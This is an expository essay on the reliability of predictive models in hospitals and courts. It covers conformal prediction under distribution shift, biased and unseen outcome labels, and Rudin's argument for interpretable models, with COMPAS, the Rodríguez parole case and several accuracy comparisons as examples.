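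The result is alarming because some of the software gave no sign of trouble. The logistic regression model gave every Boston patient a single answer, indicating no uncertainty, and 23.7% of the answers were right. Exactly the same share of patients had the disease, so the model had probably labelled everyone as ill.

Other medical studies found smaller losses. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2% on images from another source. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, the guarantee seems to have held. A statistical test showed that the outside lymphoma samples differed from the original data, but the method misclassified 26 of 789 (3.3%), below the 5% limit.

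Detecting a shift, then, isn't enough to tell how much coverage will fall. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) shows this for the COVID-19 pandemic, using supply-chain records rather than patient data. Lee trained models for eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms, on data from before February 2020 and calibrated them on data from the next six months. Coverage on later orders fell by 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points, depending on the task. Standard shift detectors detected a shift in all eight tasks but were almost no help in telling which would fail.

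Lee found that a model's reliance on its most important input was a better warning sign. The three worst failures were in models where one input accounted for over 40% of total feature importance, but the same was true of the model that lost only 0.1 points. The sign worked for gradient-boosted trees, the type used in the second version of Epic's sepsis model, and much less well for neural networks.

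#### Reweighting

If only the mix of patients has changed, the new hospital can correct for it by weighting the calibration cases. Each case's weight is the share of that kind of patient at the new hospital divided by the share in the calibration data. In the example above, each complex case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each routine case gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The software then finds the cutoff from the weighted scores. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this method for prediction sets.

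The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires that patients with the same recorded facts have the same chance of each diagnosis at both hospitals. It also requires that every kind of patient at the new hospital could have appeared in the calibration data. If children could not have appeared in those data, for example, no weighting can extend the guarantee to them. The proof also assumes that the weights are correct, but in practice they have to be estimated.

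Reweighting also makes it more likely that an unlucky calibration set will produce a poor cutoff, because a few heavily weighted cases can move the cutoff a long way (Pournaderi, 2026, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*). By a standard approximation, 1,000 calibration cases with the weights above carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

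*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* reports a test on pancreatic cancer in which coverage was about 85% in a new group of patients, against a target of 95%. Reweighting to correct for the changed mix of patients left coverage about the same. A likely reason is that the relation between the measurements and the labels had changed too.

A guarantee can fail when hospitals differ in whom they test. If one hospital measures lactate in everyone and another only in patients who look very ill, a missing value means different things in the two places. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes separate cutoffs for patients with and without a chosen measurement. This stops the two groups from sharing an unsuitable cutoff, but it can't help if errors within a group become more common at the new hospital.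 Berk and Kuchibhotla note that changes in the legal system can also invalidate the guarantee, such as when a legislature revises a criminal statute or a court changes its release policy.

#### Using outcomes from the new setting

*Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts the cutoff as outcomes arrive. With a 10% limit, each list that omits the true answer lowers the permitted error level nine times as much as each list that includes it raises the level. A lower level makes later lists longer. The level therefore stays steady only if one list in ten is wrong, and in the long run the error rate approaches 10% even if the population keeps changing. But the method needs the true answers quickly, and a parole board may wait two years for them. The error rate can also be temporarily far above 10% after a sudden change. In Lee's tests, the method restored coverage after severe shifts, but the lists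 became much less informative.

The most dependable repair is to recalibrate on labelled cases from the new setting. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses half of a small local sample to train a second model that predicts where the old one will be wrong, and the other half to calibrate prediction sets that use these predictions. The method needs no assumption about how the populations differ, but it requires correct labels from the new setting, and its marginal guarantee lasts only until the population changes again.

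#### Monitoring

Hospitals can look for failures without knowing the true diagnoses by tracking how often the software fails to give a single answer. In *The dashboard says “perfect”*, a study of software that detects network intrusions, this rate jumped as coverage fell from 90% to between 15% and 38%. Tracking it would also have given a warning about the skin-lesion software, because the share of patients with a single answer fell from 51% to 26%. But it would have missed the failure of Eniolade's logistic regression model, which always gave a single answer. Checking the true diagnosis for a random sample of 100 patients would have exposed that failure, since about 76 answers would have been wrong instead of ten.

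### When the recorded outcome is wrong or missing

Even with a labelled sample from the right population, a guarantee can only limit errors as the records define them. Suppose a court uses a tool that sorts defendants into "low risk" and "high risk", and a valid bound shows that police rearrest at most 10% of those labelled "low risk". If police arrest half of the people who reoffend, up to 20% of the low-risk group may be reoffending. In a neighbourhood where police arrest only a quarter of them, the figure may be 40%. Berk and Kuchibhotla removed minor arrests from their model's inputs because these may depend on police discretion, but the model still predicts arrests.

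Medical records have the same weakness when doctors and software miss the same patients. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors record it in 80. An alarm that catches 76 of those 80 has a measured miss rate of 5%. If it catches only four of the 20 unrecorded cases, its true miss rate is 20%, and the other 16 appear in the hospital's data as healthy patients for whom the alarm correctly did not go off.

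Having a second expert review a random sample of records can help estimate how often the recorded diagnoses are wrong. The software's error rate is at most that rate plus the rate at which the software disagrees with the records. This bound applies to errors over all patients, but it doesn't limit the miss rate for a rare disease, because the wrong records may outnumber the ill patients.

#### Outcomes nobody sees

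A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them. This problem is called *selective labels*. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge releases the 60 who seem safest in person. Police rearrest six of them, or 10%. If the court then starts releasing everyone with this record, the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, depending on how many of the other 40 are rearrested. More data on released defendants can't narrow this range. Reweighting that data doesn't help either, because the judge relied on impressions that aren't in the record.

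Counting every unseen case as an error gives a safe limit on the error rate, but the limit is useful only if few cases are missing. This approach worked in the IDx-DR trial, where 40 of the 892 participants lacked a complete reference grading. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can also look at the most lenient judges. If one of them releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, only ten outcomes are missing.

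Doctors usually take a biopsy only if a scan looks suspicious, so if software clears a patient who has cancer, the error may stay hidden until symptoms appear. A study that ends before then will count the error as a correct answer.

#### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a sepsis alarm flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent 30 of those cases. The hospital will record 70 false alarms, although only 40 of those patients would have avoided sepsis without treatment. If the hospital then raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, it may stop flagging some of the patients whose sepsis early antibiotics would have prevented.

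A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. In the probation department that Kuchibhotla and Berk studied, people with worse forecasts could face frequent drug tests and GPS tracking, which give officers more chances to catch a violation. In the department's randomised trial, lighter supervision made little difference to rearrests, but the trial included only low-risk offenders.

Calibration can't separate a forecast's accuracy from its effects, because the records contain only what happened after people had acted on the forecast. A hospital could separate the two by running the sepsis alarm silently on randomly chosen wards, where staff give their usual care without seeing the alerts, and counting how many of the flagged patients there develop sepsis.

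## What is the case for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes?

Counting a model's errors doesn't show how it reaches its answers. Hospitals and courts that want to understand a black box's answers often add a post hoc explanation. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions they should use an interpretable model instead, because the explanation may not match what the black box does. Her argument would be much weaker without her further claim that interpretable models are usually just as accurate.

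### Five problems with explained black boxes

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation that matched the black box for every input would be the same function, so a hospital could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation that is simpler than the black box must therefore be wrong about the black box's output for some inputs.

An explanation may use different facts from the black box it explains, even if it gives nearly the same outputs. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the American data Rudin has studied, so a second model that uses race could imitate the first fairly well. A judge who read the second model as an explanation of the first would conclude that the defendant got a high score for being Black, although the first model doesn't use race.

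An explanation can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, because such maps tend to highlight edges. Saliency maps show which parts of the image affected the result but not how the network used them. Researchers often print only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label would look much the same.

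The fourth problem is that a black-box score is hard to combine with facts outside the database. A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the charge suggests, or that the defendant has just completed drug treatment. A point score shows how much each prior offence adds, so the judge can weigh the new fact on the same scale, but a judge given an unexplained 7 out of 10 can't tell whether the score already includes it. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

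Finally, complicated inputs make mistakes more likely. A COMPAS form has at least 130 entries. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). If errors cluster, perhaps because some clerks are careless, fewer forms have errors but those forms have more of them.

Many of these errors would not affect a particular score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) accept in their reply to critics, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, that the COMPAS score for violence uses at most 26 of the items. At the same error rate, 23% of forms would have a mistake in one of those 26, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. But a single mistake usually matters more in a short model. In California, someone using a very simple scoring system entered a figure for a defendant's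 criminal history that was far too low. The defendant went free before trial and murdered a bystander.

### COMPAS

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), describes it as a statistical assessment of offenders' risks and needs, for use alongside professional judgement. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, explain how it works, as far as outsiders can tell. An official completes a questionnaire of up to 137 items, one of which asks how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage. The software combines the answers into subscales, such as history of violence and substance abuse. It adds up the relevant subscales and terms for the person's current age and age at first arrest, then converts the total into a score from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local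 population. It produces one score for any new crime and another for violent crime.

COMPAS is a black box because Northpointe treats its weights as a trade secret. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. Northpointe replies that every agency using the tool has full access to its logic, but that access doesn't extend to the people it scores. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) points out that secrecy makes it hard to check whether a score came from correct inputs, and that such tools come with no independent guarantee of performance. In Florida records, Rudin, Wang and Coker found a defendant with 22 arrests, including one for attempted armed robbery, who had the lowest possible score for violence. They suspect a data error but can't confirm it.

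#### Glenn Rodríguez's parole

In July 2016 the parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, explaining that COMPAS had ranked him "high risk". He had a job and a home waiting for him and had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

Rodríguez found a mistake on his form after the denial. Question 19 asks the evaluator whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues", and his evaluator had evidently answered yes. Rodríguez then compared his results with those of other prisoners. According to Wexler's article in The Society Pages, one man had the same answers as Rodríguez except on question 19. When an evaluator reassessed another prisoner and changed only that answer from yes to no, that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1.

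Wexler's two accounts differ on how much this proved. According to the Washington Monthly article, Rodríguez showed that the error mattered. Her *New York Times* article, preserved by AI Incident Database and News Sniffer, reports that he couldn't explain the error's effect to the board without knowing the weights. The accounts probably differ because he had good evidence about question 19 but no way to recalculate his score. He went back to the board in 2017 with the same faulty score, won parole and left prison in mid-May. If COMPAS had been a published point score, he could have corrected the answer and added up the new total himself.

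A corrected score might not have freed him sooner, because New York's board often disregards COMPAS. Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* found that commissioners frequently cited safety concerns that contradicted the tool's scores. San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* reports that most people denied parole in the 168 hearings Vera examined had low scores. The board was still using a version of COMPAS in 2023, when Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023) summarised an op-ed by law professor Martha Rayner criticising its secrecy.

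#### ProPublica's analysis

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) made COMPAS famous with *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. Using records from Broward County, Florida, they concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica reported that judges in nine states received risk assessments at sentencing at the time.

The journalists had two main pieces of evidence. COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. They also fitted a regression, a simple model that predicted COMPAS scores from race, age, criminal history and other facts, and race had a large effect in it. Rudin objects that this regression only approximated COMPAS, and that the journalists mistook it for COMPAS itself.

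The regression put ages into three broad groups and treated everyone in a group alike. Suppose a score depends only on age and is 8 at age 19 and 6 at age 24. If most Black defendants under 25 are 19 and most White ones are 24, Black defendants in this group will score almost two points higher on average. A regression that treats 19 and 24 as the same age will attribute the difference to race. In Broward County, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for White defendants.

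Rudin and colleagues tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. According to its manual, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to people with no earlier record, and should show the effect of age alone. The manual's formula implies that these lowest scores lie on a straight line, but in the data they formed a curve. (Northpointe responded that the formula was an informal description.) Rudin and colleagues subtracted the curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race as a predictor hardly helped. With their most accurate method, it reduced the typical error for the general score from 0.521 to 0.506.

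Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel had already argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that ProPublica failed to show racial bias. The criticism of the regression is convincing, but the reconstruction is also an approximation of a secret model. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 items on education, work and substance abuse, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their account.

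The difference in false positives also exists whatever the formula is. Rudin and colleagues answer that a rule predicting arrest for everyone aged 24 or under produces a gap of about ten percentage points between the races, though COMPAS's gap is larger. So a gap alone doesn't prove that a model uses race. Whether courts should accept such a gap is a separate question, which would be easier to debate if everyone could read the formula. Publishing the formula would settle most of this dispute, so COMPAS is better evidence against secrecy than against complicated models.

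### How interpretable models are built

Doctors and criminologists have written simple rules and point scores by hand for decades. Rudin develops methods to find models of the same form automatically and make them as accurate as possible.

#### Rule lists

Rudin's example of a rule list for predicting arrests came from an algorithm named CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), which found it in the Broward County data:

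1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list has three rules and a default, which is the last line. Rudin and colleagues value it because people can see what it does and criticise it. For instance, anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record but not for a 24-year-old with three prior offences. They don't recommend that courts use it.

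CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. A three-rule list with a 33% error rate would score 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36, and a ten-rule list would need an error rate below 26% to beat it.

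Checking every list is possible only for tiny problems. With 100 conditions to choose from, going from three rules to ten raises the number of possible lists from 15.5 million to more than 10^23. CORELS avoids most of this work by building lists from the top and abandoning beginnings that can't lead to a better list. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.36, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35% of cases. Later rules can't correct those errors, because they apply only to cases that the earlier rules didn't cover. Every list with this beginning therefore scores at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, and CORELS can discard them all at once. It also skips lists that are equivalent to those already considered.

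The search took under a minute on the Broward County data, and it ends with a proof that no better list exists. Older methods add one condition at a time and may end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. But the proof covers only the training data, the conditions the developer supplied and the chosen λ. The developer still needs a held-out test to estimate the error rate for new defendants.

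The reason for a single decision can sometimes be short even when the model is long. For example, a bank's model might contain hundreds of combinations of facts, each enough to refuse a loan, but a rejected applicant needs to see only one combination that applied.

#### Point scores

RiskSLIM is an algorithm that designs point scores. It chooses a whole number of points from −10 to 10 for each fact and minimises

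average logistic loss + λ × number of facts with non-zero points

The logistic loss is small when the score gives the actual outcome a high probability and large when it gives it a very low one. Each extra point multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 2.7. One RiskSLIM score for arrest within three years of release has only five terms, each worth 1 or −1 points.

Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression is easier but can ruin the model. If three facts each have a weight of 0.4, rounding reduces all three to zero, although together they add 1.2 points.

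RiskSLIM instead replaces the curved loss function with flat planes that lie on or below it, which makes the problem much easier to solve. If the solution includes a fraction, such as 2.5 points for a prior arrest, the algorithm splits the problem into one version with at most 2 points and another with at least 3. If all the points are whole numbers, it calculates the true loss and adds a plane that touches the curve there. The planes also set a lower limit on the loss, so the algorithm can stop when the lowest loss it has found is at or near that limit. This takes a few minutes for a moderate number of variables. One of Rudin's medical collaborators had spent months adding and removing variables and rounding by hand before turning to RiskSLIM.

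#### Additive models

An additive model gives each input a curve instead of a fixed number of points. The total might be *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(blood pressure) + *f*₃(lactate), and a doctor can look at each curve separately. The curve for age could rise slowly until 65 and steeply afterwards. The main limitation is that age can't change the effect of blood pressure unless the developer adds a term for the pair. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. An additive model that needed no separate explanation won one of the prizes.

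#### Prototype networks

The bird-identifying network that Rudin describes has an extra "prototype layer" at the end. During training, this layer picks out parts of training images as typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and the network learns a measure of similarity between image parts. The network predicts the class with the highest weighted sum of similarities.

A prototype network shows the user the comparisons it actually makes, but a deep network still calculates the similarities. A radiologist could see that the network had matched a shadow on an X-ray to a known tumour, but not whether shape, brightness or something else made them similar. Prototype networks are therefore less interpretable than rule lists, but more interpretable than ordinary networks with saliency maps.

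### Two flaws in medical models

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) recall a 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues of models for pneumonia patients. One model had learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that kept them safe. Testing the model on held-out records wouldn't have revealed the danger, since those records reflect the same treatment.

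A rule-based model that researchers had also trained on the data revealed the problem, because it contained the rule that asthma lowers risk. Doctors could see at once that this made no medical sense. An additive model would show this pattern as a negative contribution for asthma, which the developer could remove.

The second example is a neural network that Zech and colleagues trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Rudin reports that it was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. Staff usually bring portable machines to patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room, so the word helps predict illness. But the word isn't evidence about the lungs, and the network could fail in a hospital that uses the machines differently.

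Rudin believes that an interpretable model would have exposed this flaw, but concedes that "even an explainable model" would have too. This concession is important because a saliency map that highlights the word "portable" is enough to warn a radiologist, even if it shows nothing else about the network.

### Does an imperfect explanation make a model untrustworthy?

Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with a black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Users then can't trust the explanations, and so they can't trust the black box either.

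The last step doesn't follow if trusting the black box means relying on its error rate. Suppose a black box classifies patients as ill or healthy and gets 2% of them wrong in a held-out test, while a simpler model agrees with it on 90% of them. The 2% comes from comparing the black box with the true diagnoses, so the simpler model doesn't affect it. The two models disagree on 10% of patients, and the black box is wrong on at most 2%, so it is right in at least 80% of the disagreements.

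Agreement is also a poor measure of an explanation. If a sepsis alarm flags 10% of patients, the "explanation" that it never flags anyone agrees with it for 90% of patients but explains none of the alarms. However, software can compare the two outputs for each patient and withhold the explanation when they differ, so doctors don't have to guess which tenth is wrong. This check can't catch an explanation that reaches the same output for a different reason, as in the example about race. That possibility is a stronger objection to such explanations than their 90% agreement rate.

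Many post hoc methods don't try to copy the whole model. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes how LIME fits a simple equation to a black box's behaviour around a single case. SHAP takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. If the average risk is 10% and a patient's is 15%, it might assign +2 percentage points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to medication. Other explanations state a single fact, for example that the alarm would not have gone off if the patient's lactate had been normal. Anyone who can run the model can check such a statement, and it may be exactly true. Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" therefore applies only to those meant to replace the whole model.

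Still, the popular methods have serious faults. *Position*, a paper calling for formal standards of correctness, reviews results in which these methods assign importance to inputs that are statistically unrelated to the outcome. But a model may use such an input, for example to cancel noise in another measurement, and then the weights of an interpretable model can mislead a doctor in the same way. *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* puts the fidelity of LIME and SHAP at only 30–40% in medical imaging. This figure isn't comparable with Rudin's 90%, because it can't be the rate of agreement on yes-or-no answers, which would be about 50% for a coin flip.

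*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate a black box but argues that they are still useful. Its best evidence is an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the black box's predictions alone, because they were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. The paper also points out that other people rely on doctors' explanations, even though these often don't match how the doctors reached their judgements.

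They acknowledge the evidence on the other side. In some studies, explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's output without checking it, or led to worse results than giving no explanation. Explanation methods have produced reassuring pictures for untrained networks, and may fail to reveal a misleading clue, such as "portable", when nobody suspects it. Hatherley and colleagues suggest precautions, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the software's.

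The X-ray experiment is good evidence against the claim that an unfaithful explanation is useless, because it directly measured the accuracy of the radiologists' decisions. It is weaker evidence against Rudin's main argument, because the comparison was with an unexplained black box, not an interpretable model. The defence also works better for hospitals than for courts, because a radiologist can benefit from an explanation that is only roughly right, while a prisoner like Rodríguez needs the actual calculation to show that an error changed his score.

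### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin first proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. Selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. A second, weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable modelling methods are, so that buyers could judge whether the black box was worth having. Developers would also have to try building an interpretable model.

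Rudin wants regulation because she doesn't expect the market to solve the problem. A company can charge for a secret model's predictions, but it would struggle to charge for three rules that a judge can memorise. The company also doesn't suffer when a mistake in a score keeps someone in prison. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for interpretable models and releasing the models to the public. She acknowledges that her first proposed rule could discourage companies from doing useful work if regulators applied it too broadly.

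The first proposal also needs a definition of "the same level of performance". Accuracy alone is not enough, so regulators would have to compare the errors that matter for the decision and specify how small a difference still counts as equal performance.

Rudin's second proposal, the reporting rule, would be easier to apply. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) describes a prisoner classification system that Michigan planned to start testing on December 1, 2026, with technology from the nonprofit Recidiviz. A prisoner's classification affects how freely they can move and which programmes they can join. Officials expect the system to make predictions of violence about 30% more accurate, but they didn't explain in their announcement how they calculated this. If the system is a black box, the rule would require the accuracy of an interpretable alternative,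 such as a short point score fitted to the same prison records, to appear alongside that figure.

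## Do interpretable models make more errors than black boxes?

Rudin's proposals depend on her claim that interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes. The evidence mostly supports this claim for records with a few dozen meaningful variables, such as age, test results or prior arrests. On these records, interpretable models usually match black boxes or have a slightly lower AUC, although even that small difference can mean many more missed cases. For images, free text and open-ended diagnosis, the most accurate systems are black boxes.

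### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same training data and the same amount of tuning for both models. If a researcher spends weeks tuning a new neural network and compares it with an old point score, the result mostly reflects the difference in effort. A fair comparison also tests both models on patients from another hospital or a later period, since a model may have learned patterns specific to one hospital.

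The researcher also needs a confidence interval for the difference between the models' error rates. Suppose one model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 patients and another misclassifies 110 of the same 1,000, a difference of one percentage point. If 90 of the patients they misclassify are the same, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 percentage points. If only 10 are the same, it runs from about −1.7 to 3.7. The difference is not statistically significant in either case, but this does not prove that the models are equally good.

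Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) come close to this standard in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*. They predicted death within a year of a heart transplant, using American registry data on 50,356 patients. They trained models on transplants from 2000 to 2016, tuned them on the next three years and tested them on 2020 to 2022. Conditions had changed by then, with 55% of patients in intensive care before the operation, up from 30% in the training data.

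The first five models were a published risk score, a logistic regression and three black boxes (a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, a program for building gradient-boosted trees). Their AUCs ranged from 0.619 to 0.646. Two interpretable additive models, tuned on the same patients for the same goal, scored 0.645 and 0.647. A third, which uses small neural networks to fit its curves, scored 0.615.

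Pigot and colleagues also converted each of the five models into a nomogram, a chart on which a doctor adds up points for each factor. The charts' AUCs ranged from 0.003 below to 0.011 above those of the original models. Shortening the charts sometimes lowered the AUC. An eight-term chart made from the random forest had an AUC 0.023 below that of the better additive model (interval 0.011 to 0.036).

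This is good evidence that a black box was unnecessary for this task. But all the models predicted death poorly, probably because the registry lacks important facts about the surgery and the patient, which a complicated model can't supply.

Comparisons can also be unfair to the black box. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces a benchmark on a small heart-disease dataset in which an additive model scored 0.898, plain logistic regression 0.895, and XGBoost 0.851. XGBoost probably overfitted, since it scored four points below logistic regression, and better tuning might have closed much of the gap. The benchmark comes from the documentation of the software package that includes the additive model. When Liyanage and Thayasivam ran that model themselves, it scored 0.887.

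### Why a simple model can be as accurate

Rudin explains the success of interpretable models with the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. She argues that a large set probably includes a model that people can understand.

Noise makes the set of near-best models larger. Suppose there are 100 equally common types of defendant, and a model predicts "rearrest" or "no rearrest" for each type. In a noisy problem, each type's chance of rearrest is either 35% or 65%. The best model predicts the likelier outcome for every type and is wrong 35% of the time. Reversing its prediction for one type raises the error on that type from 35% to 65%, which adds 0.3 percentage points to the overall error. If the set includes every model within two percentage points of the best error, a model can reverse up to six of the best model's predictions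 and stay in the set, so about 1.27 billion models qualify.

In a problem with little noise, each type has either a 1% or a 99% chance of the outcome. Reversing the best model's prediction for one type adds 0.98 percentage points to the error rate, so only the 5,051 models with at most two reversals stay within the error limit.

A large set of good models may not contain a simple one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) assumes that every complicated model is close to a simple one, meaning that the two make almost the same predictions. If the set is large enough to include everything within a certain distance of some complicated model, it also includes that model's simple neighbour. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that analysts with noisy data tend to choose simpler types of model to avoid overfitting. A larger share of the models they then search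 through are good.

This argument depends heavily on the closeness assumption. If an illness depends on an intricate combination of twenty measurements, there may be no short rule list that comes close to the best model, however noisy the data are. The theory also doesn't provide a way to find the simple model, and nobody can count the set directly for a realistic problem. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests that, in practice, the set may be large when many different algorithms perform well on the same data. Many different algorithms do perform well on the heart-transplant data.

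*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise. A clear photograph usually contains enough information to identify the object in it, but a criminal record leaves much uncertainty about whether someone will be rearrested within two years. So the theory gives more reason to expect a good simple model for predicting rearrest than for classifying images.

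### Predicting crime

The best-known comparisons use the Broward County records from ProPublica's investigation. Rudin reports that a three-rule list produced by CORELS from these records is about as accurate as COMPAS. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) lists an AUC of 0.65 for both COMPAS and a rule based only on age and prior crimes, but these figures look more like accuracies. In 2018 Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS was correct for 65% of defendants in these records, and that a model using only age and number of prior convictions was correct for 67%.

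These results reflect poorly on COMPAS, but they are weak evidence about black boxes in general. The simple models had an advantage because researchers fitted them to Broward County's own records, while the designers of COMPAS did not fit it to those records. COMPAS is also a black box because it is secret, not because it is complicated, so these comparisons don't test whether a complicated model would do better.

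Researchers have since built many complicated models. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies of 40 black-box models. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but only three of the studies tested a model on outside data. The 0.99 came from a Brazilian model with no such test. An XGBoost model that predicted violent reoffending within six months had an AUC of 0.85 at first and 0.69 in another location.

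The reviewers rated 31 of the studies as having a high risk of bias. One common fault was too little data. For black boxes, the reviewers recommend data on more than 20 violent people per input variable, but half the models had fewer than ten. They don't recommend using any of the models.

The review excluded interpretable models, so it can't show which kind is better. Kozhevnikova and colleagues nevertheless advise reserving black boxes for large, complex datasets, because these models are unlikely to beat regression on routine records. One study they cite found that a random forest did not outperform logistic regression in predicting sexual reoffending. But it had 37 variables and only 46 reoffenders, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The advice seems sensible, but mainly because nobody has shown that the black boxes in this field are worth their extra complexity.

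### Medical and other tabular data

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) reports a small advantage for black boxes. Across eight public datasets, four types of black box had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model. Only three of the datasets are medical (breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease), and others concern spam and wine quality. The confidence intervals, about ±0.004, reflect only how the researchers split each dataset, so they don't show how the gap would vary on new medical problems.

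Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions between variables, such as when a drug is dangerous only for older patients. Their additive model had no terms for pairs of variables, and adding a few might narrow the gap.

They read the result as mild evidence against Rudin. When they built a predictor using only SHAP explanations of the black boxes, it scored 0.895, almost as high as the additive model. A hospital could therefore keep the more accurate black box and still see nearly everything the additive model would have shown. However, like the additive model, the explanations omit the interactions, which they credit for the black box's higher accuracy.

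The gap was larger in a study of falls in hospital. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2026) used records from three Johns Hopkins hospitals, where nurses add up points for 18 risk factors. The existing score had an AUC of 0.86. Adjusting the points and adding facts from the patient's record raised the AUC to 0.91. XGBoost reached 0.94 with the same information.

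Part of the difference may come from restrictions that Ganjkhanloo and colleagues placed on the point score. No risk factor could subtract points, and within some categories a more serious factor could not add fewer points than a milder one. XGBoost had no such restrictions. A more flexible interpretable model might have scored higher than 0.91.

Falls are rare, and precautions prevent some of them, so the researchers trained the models to predict risk labels rather than falls. They labelled patients "high risk" mainly if nurses had repeatedly given them at least six intensive precautions within three days, and "low risk" if nurses had given them at most one. XGBoost may therefore simply be better at predicting what nurses do. Of the 329 labelled hospital stays that included a fall, 108 were "low risk". The study also left out 12,827 stays that fitted neither label, which probably made the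 task easier for every model.

#### From an AUC gap to missed patients

The number of extra patients a model misses depends on the threshold, so an AUC gap has to be converted using assumptions. Suppose that each model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for high-risk and low-risk patients. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is then

√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard bell curve that has the stated share of the area to its left. This gives 2.20 for XGBoost and 1.90 for the point score. Suppose also that the hospital sets each threshold so that the model flags 10% of low-risk patients. XGBoost would then catch 82% of high-risk patients and the point score 73%. For every 1,000 high-risk patients, the point score would miss about 270 and XGBoost about 180.

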